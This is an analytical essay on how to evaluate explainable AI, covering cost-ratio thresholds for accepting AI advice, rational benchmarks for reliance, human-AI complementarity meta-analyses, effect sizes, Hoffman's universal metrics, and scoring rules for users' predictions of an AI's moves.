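The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the user should reject any output with more than a 1 in 21 (about 4.8 percent) chance of being wrong. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. A hospital therefore needs to say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, but it does not need to put a price on a life.

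Programmers who keep the default threshold of 50 percent in the machine-learning library scikit-learn are treating false positives and false negatives as equally costly, often without noticing. The library's documentation calls this default "most likely not optimal". Its example, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, uses German credit records, where mistaking a bad credit risk for a good one costs five times as much as the opposite error. With those costs, a lender should refuse anyone whose probability of being a bad risk exceeds one in six, or about 17 percent.

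### One catch rate and two verdicts

The same reasoning applies to a whole explanation. In an invented example, an AI system gives advice in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Without an explanation, users accept all the advice. With one, they catch 60 of the 100 errors but wrongly reject 45 of the 900 correct outputs. The explanation therefore reduces the total cost only if 60 × C_FN is greater than 45 × C_FP, which means that the cost of a miss must be more than 0.75 times the cost of a wrongful rejection.

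If wrongful rejections stay at 45, the catch rate at which the explanation would break even depends on the relative cost of a miss. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a wrongful rejection, 45 wrongful rejections are as bad as 2.25 misses, so the required catch rate is 2.25 percent. If a miss costs half as much, they are as bad as 90 misses, and the required rate is 90 percent. The measured rate of 60 percent is above the first threshold but below the second.

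The cost formula leads to the same conclusion. Of the 105 outputs that users rejected, 60 (57 percent) were wrong. If a miss costs half as much as a wrongful rejection, rejecting an output is worthwhile only when the probability that it is wrong exceeds 67 percent. As a group, the rejected outputs fell below that threshold, so accepting them all would have cost less.

A buyer who looked only at accuracy might see the rise from 90 percent to 91.5 percent as an improvement, but accuracy counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) addresses a related problem for laboratories that rely on simulators, metrics or AI judges to make a choice. It shows how to calculate the largest regret, or shortfall from the best available choice, consistent with an evaluator's reported agreement score.

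The required catch rate falls as misses become more dangerous because the baseline is accepting everything. When misses are very harmful, that policy is so bad that almost any explanation improves on it. This may seem odd, since Rudner's drug example suggests the reverse, and *Inductive risk understanding and opaque machine learning models* argues that greater inductive risk demands more transparency about a model's inferences. But the hospital could also ignore the AI and reject everything, which would avoid all 100 misses but cause 900 wrongful rejections. Rejecting everything is better than accepting everything once a miss is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

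| Cost of a miss, in wrongful rejections | Catch rate needed to beat accepting everything | Catch rate needed to beat rejecting everything | Is 60% enough to beat both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | Any | No |
| 1 | 45% | Any | Yes |
| 20 | 2.25% | 57.25% | Yes, barely |
| 50 | 0.9% | 82.9% | No |

Against the second baseline, the required catch rate does rise with the danger. The explanation is worth using if a miss is between 0.75 and about 21 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. Below that range the hospital should accept everything, and above it the hospital should stop using the AI.

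Whether an explanation is worth using also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that an improved system is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, and that users still catch 60 percent of the errors and wrongly reject 5 percent of the correct outputs. They now prevent 6 misses but make about 50 wrongful rejections, so the explanation is worth using only if a miss is more than 8.25 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. A hospital that puts the ratio at five should drop the explanation, although it was right to use it with the worse system. The hospital still uses the same ratio, but the threshold has risen because the AI makes fewer errors for users to catch.

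A hospital that does not know how often the AI errs on its own patients cannot calculate expected costs. For such cases, Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought it absurdly pessimistic as a general rule but sensible under some conditions, though he admitted he could not say which. A hospital may therefore have to choose a decision rule as well as the costs.

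### The rational benchmark

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and her colleagues have worked out how to calculate the best performance anyone could achieve on a task. If a calculation can set a standard, it is not obvious why anyone would need a policy.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) first ask the researcher to specify a decision task. This consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state before seeing any evidence, and a payoff for each combination of action and state. They then imagine an ideal agent who knows how the evidence relates to the states and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Comparing this agent's scores with people's gives three values.

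| Value | How to calculate it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | The ideal agent's score with all the details of each case, minus its score when it must take the same action every time | The most that anyone could gain from information about individual cases |
| Human-complementary | The ideal agent's score with all the details, minus its score when it sees only what people decided unaided | How much of that information people are not already using |
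| Behavioural | People's average payoff with the explanation, minus their average payoff without it | What the explanation actually achieves |

The ideal agent gains nothing from the explanation itself. Software produces a heatmap, for example, from the details of the case and the AI's prediction, and the ideal agent already makes full use of both. An explanation of this kind can help only people who miss something in the information they already have. The theoretic value is therefore a property of the task and is the same for every explanation.

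Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* recommends calculating the first two values before showing anyone an explanation. If both are small, we can learn little about the explanation from a disappointing user study, because there was hardly anything to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman found an example in an experiment on judging whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people were not already using, so their failure to help was not very surprising.

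An earlier paper applies the same approach to reliance. Researchers usually say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Hullman explained, in reply to a reader of another blog post, that this definition can penalise people for choosing rationally. Someone who correctly judges that the AI is more likely to be right, and follows it, counts as over-relying if the AI then turns out to be wrong.

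*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's own answer and the AI's. The baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better. The benchmark is the score from choosing the answer with the better expected score in each case. The appropriate level of reliance is how often this ideal decision-maker follows the AI when it disagrees with the person.

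In an invented example, the baseline is 70 points, the benchmark is 90 and people score 75. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI exactly as often as these people did would score 88. Of the 20 points between baseline and benchmark, people therefore lost 2 by following the AI too often or too rarely, and 13 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss, and express them as shares of the 20 points, here 10 and 65 percent. In an experiment with law-school admission questions, the original researchers had blamed over-reliance for the failure of explanations to help. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their scores very little compared with following it on the wrong questions.

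This answers the worry that "appropriate" reliance cannot be defined without a policy. Once someone has specified the task and the payoffs, anyone can calculate the appropriate level of reliance and the probability at which to reject an output. A hospital board that chose a different threshold would be making a mistake by its own standards. The claim that metrics come from policy is therefore too broad, because policy can supply the payoffs, but the threshold also depends on the facts.

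The benchmark is an ideal, but in decision theory the board does not need a separate standard for how close to it is close enough. Guo, Ustun and Hullman want an explanation's effect to be large relative to the baseline, without saying how large. The board can instead compare its options and choose the one with the highest expected payoff, after subtracting the cost of the explanation. If reading each explanation in the earlier example takes time worth a hundredth of a wrongful rejection, 1,000 explanations cost as much as 10 wrongful rejections. The explanation is then worth using only if a miss costs more than about 0.92 of a wrongful rejection, up from 0.75.

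### Where the payoffs come from

The payoffs are harder to settle by calculation. In one demonstration by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, a physician must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing no biopsy has a constant payoff between the two. The ideal physician orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds that constant. The researchers set the constant at 0.5 "for demonstration purposes", and calculated from hospital records and chest X-rays that information about individual patients could add about 0.12 to the payoff, or roughly a quarter of the baseline.

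Setting the constant at 0.5 makes a needless biopsy as bad as a missed disease. A physician who thought a missed disease nine times as bad would set it at 0.1 and order a biopsy at any probability above 10 percent. The benchmark would then have to be recalculated, even though the X-rays had not changed. The paper's three other demonstrations score people by accuracy, which also treats both errors as equally bad. In one, people must detect whether a language model's training data included toxic comments, and a safety team would probably rather raise a false alarm than miss such a model.

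Equal costs are a reasonable choice for demonstrating a method, but a hospital would have to justify the costs it chose. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk that refers to the severity of consequences for "something that humans value". Doctors can find out how often a needless biopsy causes complications and how many patients die after a missed diagnosis. They can also ask patients how they would weigh these harms against each other. Someone still has to decide whether to use the patients' answers, the doctors' or the insurer's.

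Even the factual side of the calculation can contain earlier judgements. In the biopsy demonstration, Guo, Ustun and Hullman used age-specific blood-test cutoffs from medical guidelines to classify patients as having heart problems. Whoever wrote the guidelines presumably had to weigh missed cases against false alarms, much as Douglas's pathologists did with their slides.

People who disagree about payoffs can sometimes agree on which explanation is better. A new explanation that helps users catch 70 errors with 40 wrongful rejections is better than an old one that helps them catch 60 with 45, however serious each kind of mistake is. The statistician David Blackwell studied the general case, in which one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose testing for this by checking every threshold at which a decision-maker might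 switch actions. If the test succeeds, people can identify the better explanation without first setting a policy on how to weigh the mistakes.

Many comparisons depend on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful rejection. An explanation that led to 80 catches and 90 wrongful rejections would beat the old one only if a miss were more than 2.25 times as bad. The same paper suggests reporting an explanation's worst-case value across all thresholds, but that value will often be close to zero. For example, a physician who orders a biopsy at the faintest suspicion will order it whatever the X-ray shows, and therefore gains nothing from looking at it.

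It is more practical to agree on a range of cost ratios than on a single one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) offers scores that average regret over a limited range of cost ratios, so they give no weight to thresholds that nobody would use. In the example with 60 catches, board members who put the cost of a miss anywhere from 1 to 20 wrongful rejections can all vote for the explanation. They need to agree only that ratios outside the range are unreasonable, which is a much easier judgement than choosing one ratio.

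### When one party sets the costs and another bears them

Every cost falls on somebody. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are recommendations to refuse a loan, and 100 of them concern people who would have repaid. If a loan officer accepts one of those 100, the bank loses the profit on a loan, and the applicant may lose the chance to buy a house. If the officer rejects a correct recommendation, the bank makes a bad loan.

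A miss might cost the bank half as much as a wrongful rejection. The bank would then require a catch rate of 90 percent and drop an explanation that achieved only 60. The applicants who would have repaid might put the ratio at 20 and want the bank to keep the explanation, and both sides would have calculated correctly.

The bank's threshold would be even stricter with the costs in the German credit data, where a bad loan costs five times as much as turning away a good customer. At that ratio, 45 bad loans cancel out the gain from 225 good customers, and there are only 100 to find. An explanation that led to 45 bad loans would therefore lose the bank money, even if officers caught every error.

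To combine the two sets of costs, somebody has to decide whether the applicants' losses count and how much weight to give them against the bank's. A legislature could make that policy judgement without setting a catch rate. If it made the bank pay every wrongly refused applicant more than a quarter of what a bad loan costs, the bank's own ratio would rise from 0.5 to above 0.75, and the explanation with the 60 percent catch rate would become worth using.

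The bank may also control what the explanation contains. Hullman reported on a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike Luxburg, who distinguished cooperative settings, where both sides want an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones. A lender has little reason to reveal why it refused someone, because applicants could use the information to change just enough to get a loan. Different techniques give very different explanations of the same prediction, so the lender can pick one that is faithful by some definition and still hides what matters. If the benchmark uses only the lender's payoffs, it leaves out the applicant's loss.

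A decision task may leave out things that people care about. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that accurately advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explained that the department mistreats women, some students might choose physics out of indignation. They would do worse on a benchmark that counts only regret about the choice of major, but the reader thought the counsellor should give the explanation anyway. Hullman agreed that a fuller account would have to cover the value of explanations when the decision problem may be misspecified.

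## Experiments on performance: better than what, and by how much?

A hospital board that cannot agree on how serious each mistake is might instead measure how accurately doctors work with an explanation and compare that with a baseline, such as their current accuracy. If the doctors do better with the explanation, the board can buy the system without anyone deciding what score is good enough. If comparisons like this are sufficient, Hoffman and his co-authors are wrong to say that metrics come from policy. Whether the comparisons are sufficient depends on which baseline the board uses and how large an improvement it requires.

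### The choice of baseline

XAI researchers use four main baselines, each suited to a different decision.

| Baseline | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| The person working alone | Whether to give people the AI |
| The AI working alone | Whether to keep a person involved |
| The person with the AI but no explanation | Whether to add the explanation |
| Current practice | Whether to change anything |

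Current practice can be the same as any of the other baselines. In a clinic without AI, it is the doctor working alone, but if the doctors already see an AI's predictions, it is the doctor using those predictions without explanations.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how much an explanation appears to help. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three successive conditions. They were right 82.5 percent of the time unaided, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the scan had most influenced the prediction. The maker of such a system could truthfully advertise an explainable AI that improves accuracy by 6 percentage points. A hospital that already had the predictions would gain only 0.8 points from the explanation,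 a difference that was not statistically significant.

Even a comparison of people's performance with and without an explanation can overstate what the explanation contributes. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a model raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. This may not matter to a website that only wants to catch fake reviews, but a researcher testing whether the explanation method works needs the random highlights as a baseline.

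No one needs a policy to pick the baseline in any of these cases, because it follows from the decision and the available options. But policy may have determined those options. If the law requires a doctor to make the final diagnosis, for example, the hospital cannot use the AI alone, however accurate it is.

### Better than people, worse than the AI

Much of the early evidence for explanations came from comparisons with people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight studies in which people did better with an AI that explained itself than without any AI. In every one, the AI would have done better still by itself. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51.1 percent of the time, people with the AI 74.6 percent, and the AI alone 87.0 percent. In another study, people misjudged house prices by an average of $331,000 on their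 own and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model alone was off by $200,000.

Bansal and colleagues wanted to see complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. This is hard to achieve if the AI is much better than the person, so they chose cases on which the two were about equally good. They ran experiments with 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the results for the beer and book reviews. In the beer task, people had to say whether the reviewer liked the beer. The results for that task were as follows.

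| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| The AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of that answer | 88% |

People who saw the AI's answers with explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone, a result not found in any of the eight earlier studies. But they did no better than people who saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

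The researchers also had to set thresholds that the results of the experiment do not supply. To make participants try to beat the AI, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90 percent and a larger one above 95. The AI was right on only 84 percent of the reviews, so nobody could earn a bonus just by copying it.

Researchers convert results to a common unit so that they can pool tasks as different as classifying images and predicting prices. One such unit, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, with a correction for small samples. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 of these effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 but fell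 short of whichever was better alone by 0.23, and explanations made no significant difference.

One set of experiments in their collection used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73 percent accurate at both tasks below.

| Task | People | Together | Gain over people | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

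The hotel reviews are the greater success if the results are compared with people alone. But if they are compared with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, the hotel reviews are a failure and the birds are a success. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

They argue that the better of people alone and AI alone is the natural baseline when both are real options, because if people and AI together do worse than the AI alone, one might as well use the AI alone. They say the comparison with people alone suits cases in which full automation is illegal, unethical or unsafe. It can also suit work such as radiology, where people may catch a few rare but disastrous errors that hardly affect average accuracy. A hospital that keeps its radiologists for this reason has decided that some errors matter much more than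 others.

Experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse these experiments, and by October 2026 had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The remaining effect sizes, more than nine in ten, can show whether AI helped people but not whether people improved on the AI's own performance.

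In this larger collection, experiments with explanations did show bigger gains over people alone. The researchers treat this as exploratory, since these experiments may differ from the others in many ways. One possible difference is whether participants find out if they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, divided the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis by whether they told participants the correct answer after each case. Experiments with explanations and this feedback showed an average gain of 0.30 over the better of person and AI, while those with explanations but no feedback showed an average loss of 0.31.

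The gain is uncertain, because it comes from only 24 effect sizes and the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied only the feedback. Still, the result suggests that an explanation might do better than a baseline in one experiment and worse in another because of how the researchers set up the task. A hospital can find out which set-up resembles its own work, for example by checking whether its doctors learn the true diagnosis within days of a suspicious scan or never learn it.

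Results in medicine are similarly mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five and made no difference in six. In the other two, clinicians did worse with explanations than with an AI that gave none. This tally counts every improvement equally, regardless of size.

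### Statistical significance

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists achieved a balanced accuracy of 79.9 percent with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7 percent with its explanations as well. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of melanomas that doctors identify and the share of harmless moles that they correctly clear. The P value was 0.013, so if the explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1.3 percent of the time.

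This is good evidence that the explanations had some effect, but it doesn't show that 2.8 percentage points is enough to matter. The P value depends on the number of dermatologists as well as the size of the gain. If gains varied between dermatologists as much as they did here, a study of 7,600 dermatologists would produce about the same P value for a gain of 0.28 points. A study of 19 would produce a P value of about 0.22 for a gain of 2.8 points, and many readers would conclude that the explanations had failed. Similarly, the neurosurgeons' gain of 0.8 points could be real but too small for a study of 35 people to detect.

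Individual dermatologists also differed from the average. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of these changes are presumably due to chance, but if explanations really make some doctors worse, a clinic has to decide whether better diagnoses for some patients make up for worse ones for others. The clinic might avoid this problem by showing explanations only to the doctors they help, if it can identify those doctors.

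### The smallest difference that matters

Besides statistical significance, researchers can require an improvement to reach a smallest important difference, below which they treat it as too small to matter. They can base this threshold on the spread of scores. The psychologist Jacob Cohen popularised the convention that a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Medical researchers who work with patient questionnaires often require half a standard deviation.

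Anyone with the data can apply this method, even to an unfamiliar scale. The dermatologists' gain by this measure was 0.29, which is above 0.2 but below 0.5. Whether it was important therefore depends on which fraction the researchers require, and they can't determine that from the spread of scores.

The spread also depends on whom they recruit. Suppose an explanation improves everyone's score by 3 points. Among specialists whose scores have a standard deviation of 6, this is half a standard deviation and would count as important under the questionnaire rule. In a mixed group of students and specialists with a standard deviation of 15, it is a fifth and would not. Each person benefits equally in both groups, so it would be odd to adopt the explanation in one and reject it in the other for this reason alone.

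The alternative is to tie the score to an anchor, which is something outside the scale that people already care about. For a pain questionnaire, researchers might ask patients whether they feel better and take the average change in score among those who feel "a little better" as the smallest important difference. For an AI that helps with diagnosis, the anchor could be what happens to patients.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 suspicious moles are melanomas. If the dermatologists' gain of 2.8 points in balanced accuracy came entirely from identifying more melanomas, they would find about 3 more per 1,000 moles. If it came entirely from clearing more harmless moles, they would raise about 53 fewer false alarms. A clinic can discuss whether either result is worth the time doctors spend reading explanations, but it could hardly do so with a figure of 0.29 standard deviations.

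An anchor is usually more informative for this reason, but somebody still has to choose it and decide how much change in it is enough. Patients who feel a little better on a drug might not think the improvement is worth the side effects. A clinic might count melanomas found, while an insurer counts unnecessary operations. If the parties can agree on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma, they can calculate the rest from that ratio.

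In *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rosenfeld (2021) hoped to make evaluation more objective with measures that do not depend on users. He calls them "metrics", but they are measures in the sense used here. One compares the accuracy of a black-box model, whose logic people cannot follow, with that of the best transparent model. In his example, a black box detects cancer with 99.5 percent accuracy and a transparent model with 95.5 percent. The black box is justified only if the gain of 4 percentage points more than makes up for its lack of transparency.

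Rosenfeld does not say what that smallest advantage is, and suggests running user studies to find it for each goal and task. Such studies could show how much accuracy doctors would give up for transparency, but patients might choose a different amount. When the two models perform identically, he always recommends the transparent one. That recommendation is easier to defend, because it is hard to think of a policy that would favour the other model.

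The two meta-analyses contain only comparisons, but in 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues also urged researchers to specify "acceptable quality thresholds" that people, AI and the combination must meet. They did not say who should set these thresholds or how.

### Universal Metrics

Hoffman and colleagues, who separated measures from metrics, also made the most direct attempt to use comparisons to set a threshold for every context. Their "universal metrics" grade a new technology from 0 to 5 by how the best and worst performers using it compare with those using the old method. In the invented examples below, scores under the old method run from 40 to 70.

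| Level | Condition | Example of new scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0, minimal | The range is indistinguishable from the old one | 40 to 70 |
| 1, mixed | The best performer beats the old best, but the worst falls below the old worst | 35 to 80 |
| 2, improved | The worst performer beats the old worst | 45 to 65 |
| 3, good | The best performer beats the old best | 40 to 80 |
| 4, excellent | The best beats the old best and the worst beats the old worst | 45 to 80 |
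| 5, superior | The worst performer beats the old best | 71 to 78 |

A tool that gives scores from 45 to 65 is rated "improved", and one that gives scores from 40 to 80 is rated "good", which ranks higher. The first tool raises the weakest performer's score but lowers the strongest performer's, while the second leaves the weakest performer's score unchanged. The second is probably better for a team looking for the cause of a computer failure, because only one person needs to find it. A hospital concerned about its weakest X-ray reader would prefer the first. Hoffman and his co-authors do not defend the value judgement that raising the highest score matters more than raising the lowest.

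The scale also has no level for a tool that makes everyone worse, perhaps because a label for one seemed unnecessary. If new scores ran from 35 to 65, the tool would not meet any of the conditions, even the one for "minimal".

A more serious problem is that every level is relative to the old method. Suppose an operator needs a score of 80 to run a plant safely. A tool that gives scores from 71 to 78 is "superior", the highest level, but none of its users can run the plant safely. If the old method already gave scores from 95 to 99, a much cheaper tool that matched it would be only "minimal", although the plant should probably buy it. The paper also acknowledges that new kinds of work may have no old method for comparison. Evaluators would then have to start from a theory or model of how the work should go.

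Hoffman and his co-authors admit that the result of an evaluation can depend on one or two people. They argue that real operations often depend on one or two people as well, and that everyone else's score lies between the extremes. The best performer shows what is possible with the technology, and the worst may reveal a problem with training or selection that an average would hide. They also think that conventional experiments take too long, because the work will have changed by the time researchers have isolated each variable.

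This rests on what they call the Designer's Gamble, the idea that designers who promise great things from a technology should be willing to bet that the benefits will be obvious even amid the variation of real work. That is a reasonable demand of people who ask for public money, and looking at the extremes is a good way to find problems.

Comparing best and worst scores is a less reliable way to grade a tool. Suppose ten people use the old method, ten others use the new tool, and the tool makes no difference at all. The highest scorer is equally likely to be in either group, so the useless tool has an even chance of beating the old best. There is about a one in four chance that its best and worst scores are both higher than the old ones, which would make it "excellent". If thirty people tried the tool, its chance of producing the highest score would rise to three in four. Level 0 is supposed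 to catch such cases, but evaluators would first have to decide how different two ranges must be to count as distinguishable. The scale was meant to supply a threshold, but it includes none for this decision.

### Trials to criterion

The trials-to-criterion method has the same limitation, because somebody must set the criterion before researchers can count how many cases users need to reach it. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends the method because it could put different systems on a "level playing field". Researchers could compare a system for reading X-rays with one for planning rescues by how quickly people learn to use each, but different criteria can produce different rankings.

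| Criterion | Cases needed with system A | Cases needed with system B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 8 | 12 |
| 90% correct | 40 | 25 |

Suppose people learn the basics faster with system A but become proficient faster with system B. A company that trains temporary staff might choose A, and one that trains specialists might choose B. *Measures for explainable AI* calls interesting a finding from DARPA's programme that learners may need fewer than ten cases to form "reasonable" mental models. That number also depends on the standard chosen, and would presumably be higher if "reasonable" were defined more strictly.

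Researchers could avoid inventing a criterion by taking one from current practice, for example by counting how many cases users need to match the accuracy of experienced staff. This assumes that experienced staff are accurate enough, and a hospital would not accept that assumption if it bought the system because its staff were missing tumours.

Sometimes the criterion makes no difference to the ranking. If users of system A are more accurate than users of system B after any given number of cases, A's users reach every criterion first, or are the only ones to reach it. Researchers can then rank A above B without consulting anyone about policy. They can rank any number of systems on a single measure as long as they know whether higher or lower scores are better. If A's users never exceed 65 percent accuracy and B's never exceed 60, A still ranks first.

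## Experiments on understanding and satisfaction

Researchers measure understanding in several ways, while rankings like these depend on their having settled on one. The same people can do well on one measure and badly on another. Even the same answers can make an explanation look helpful or useless, depending on how researchers score them. Anyone who sets a threshold on one measure therefore needs to know what a score on it implies about scores on the others.

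### From a mental model to a number

In Hoffman and colleagues' cruise-control example, a user's score is the share of an expert's explanation that appears in the user's own account. The expert explains that a control unit calculates the car's speed from a magnet on the rotating drive shaft and operates an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage. The system adjusts the engine speed until the driver disengages it. The researchers divide this explanation into ten concepts, such as the car's speed, seven relations, such as "mounted on", and six propositions, such as the statement that the control unit calculates the speed.

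A user who states four of the six propositions scores 67 percent, but there are 15 ways to leave out two propositions from six, and some are much more serious than others. A driver who has never heard of the magnet or the motor can still use cruise control well. A driver who doesn't realise that the system keeps adjusting the engine until somebody disengages it could have an accident. For a mechanic whose customer complains that the system misjudges the car's speed, the magnet may be the most important item on the list. Whether 67 percent is rich or impoverished therefore depends on which propositions are missing and who the user is. A researcher could give the important propositions more weight, but would first have to decide what the user needs the knowledge for.

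The percentage also depends on what the researcher counts. A user who mentions nine of the ten concepts but connects them into only four of the six propositions scores 90 percent if the researcher counts concepts and 67 percent if the researcher counts propositions. False beliefs may not lower the score. A user who states all six propositions and wrongly adds that the system brakes for pedestrians still scores 100 percent for completeness.

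A coder must also decide what counts as a match. One sample comment in the paper is that the cruise control "has to control the engine throttle or accelerator". This is close to the expert's proposition about the accelerator linkage, but it leaves out the motor. Only a lenient coder would accept it. With only six propositions, each decision changes the score by 17 percentage points.

The expert's list itself contains nothing about when cruise control fails. In *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, Hoffman and colleagues rank explanations on seven levels by how well they help users make sense of an AI system. Their ranking places examples of failures above examples of successes, because failures help users discard wrong ideas about how the system works. By that reasoning, a user could score 100 percent on the list and still lack some of the most useful knowledge about cruise control.

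### Scoring predictions

The result of a prediction task depends heavily on which cases researchers choose, although the task seems to avoid these problems because they can compare each prediction with what the AI does. In *Position*, Dodge and Burnett (2020) discuss an experiment in which people watched an AI play a simple game and predicted, 14 times, which of four areas it would attack next. Nearly everyone got the fifth prediction right, including people who had seen no explanations, but almost no one got the fourth right. Random guessing would have made a quarter of them right on the fourth, so they probably shared a mistaken expectation.

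Researchers call these ceiling and floor effects. A case that almost everyone passes, or almost everyone fails, cannot show whether one group understands the AI better than another. Such cases also make a pass mark hard to interpret. People would score about 71 percent on ten cases like the fifth and four like the fourth, but about 29 percent if those numbers were reversed, even though they understood the AI equally well both times.

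Right-or-wrong scoring gets worse as the number of possible outputs grows, because it treats the AI's second choice and its thirtieth as equally bad predictions. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) tried giving partial credit. They recruited 86 people who were not studying computer science and showed them an AI playing a version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares, where four in a row wins. Each person predicted four of the AI's moves. One group saw no explanations. The other seven groups saw one or more of three charts of the scores the AI gave the squares: over time, laid out on the board, or sorted from best to worst.

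Only 10 of the 86 people got the first move right, 3 got the second, and 3 got the third. About nine in ten got the fourth, which won the game. With right-or-wrong scoring, the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then applied four other scoring rules.

| Rule | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Loss in value | The AI's own estimate of how good its chosen move is, minus its estimate for the move that the user predicted |
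| Loss in rank | The number of places between the two moves when the AI's options run from best to worst |
| Discretised loss in rank | The same ranking cut into school grades, with an A for the top four moves, a B for the next four, and so on down to F |
| Modified rank-biased overlap | The similarity, from 0 to 1, between the AI's ranking and the order in which a group's votes rank the moves, with most weight on the top places |

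The game with four areas shows how loss in value and loss in rank differ. At one point the AI expected 31 points from its best option, −28 from the next, and −284 and −313 from the other two. Someone who predicted the second option was wrong by one place and 59 points, while someone who predicted the third was wrong by two places and 315 points. Predicting the third option was therefore twice as bad as predicting the second when measured by loss in rank, but more than five times as bad when measured by loss in value.

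Koujalgi and colleagues borrowed the school grades from American classrooms, so the thresholds have nothing to do with the game, and they call the grades just one possible strategy. Grading this way changed the results a good deal. On the second move, 62 percent of people predicted the same wrong square, which earned them an A because the AI ranked it among its top four. On the second and third moves, nearly everyone went from failing to getting a high grade, and the scores still could not separate the groups.

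Koujalgi and colleagues had to correct an existing measure, rank-biased overlap. It compares the top one, top two, top three and so on of two lists, each time dividing the number of shared moves by the number of places. In one group, everyone correctly predicted the fourth move. Their list therefore had a single entry, which could match only half of the AI's top two and a third of its top three. This group scored 0.57, while a group in which some people were wrong scored 0.65. The researchers changed the formula to stop penalising short lists, and the unanimous group then scored 1. The change was sensible, but they could make it only because they already knew, independently of the measure, which group had done better.

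### The same answers, a different winner

The table below gives the average loss over all four moves for four of the eight groups, with each group's rank among all eight. Lower losses are better.

| What the group saw | Loss in value | Place | Loss in rank | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.056 | 3rd | 4.4 | 6th |
| Best-to-worst chart | 0.077 | 8th | 3.9 | 1st |
| Board and best-to-worst charts | 0.067 | 5th | 5.9 | 8th |
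| All three charts | 0.070 | 6th | 4.1 | 2nd |

The group with the best-to-worst chart did worst of all when scored by loss in value and best of all when scored by loss in rank. Most of the difference comes from the winning move, which some of the group failed to predict. Passing over a win loses a lot of value, so this one move accounts for more than half of the group's total loss in value but less than a fifth of its total loss in rank. Compared with no explanation, two of the seven sets of charts helped according to loss in value, and five according to loss in rank.

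Many of the gaps between groups are small enough to be due to chance, so this evidence is too weak to justify choosing one chart over another. But the change in the groups' order between the two columns is not due to chance, because both columns score the same answers. To judge whether explanations helped, a reader would have to decide whether missing a win is much worse than misplacing an ordinary move by the same number of places.

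Partial credit did produce one significant result. On the first move, people with the board and best-to-worst charts predicted worse moves than the other groups, measured by loss in rank (P = 0.042). This is weak evidence, because testing four moves at the 5 percent level gives nearly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. Koujalgi and colleagues also rescored the game with four areas, which had 124 players, and found no significant differences under any rule. They say it is unclear whether their techniques are good enough.

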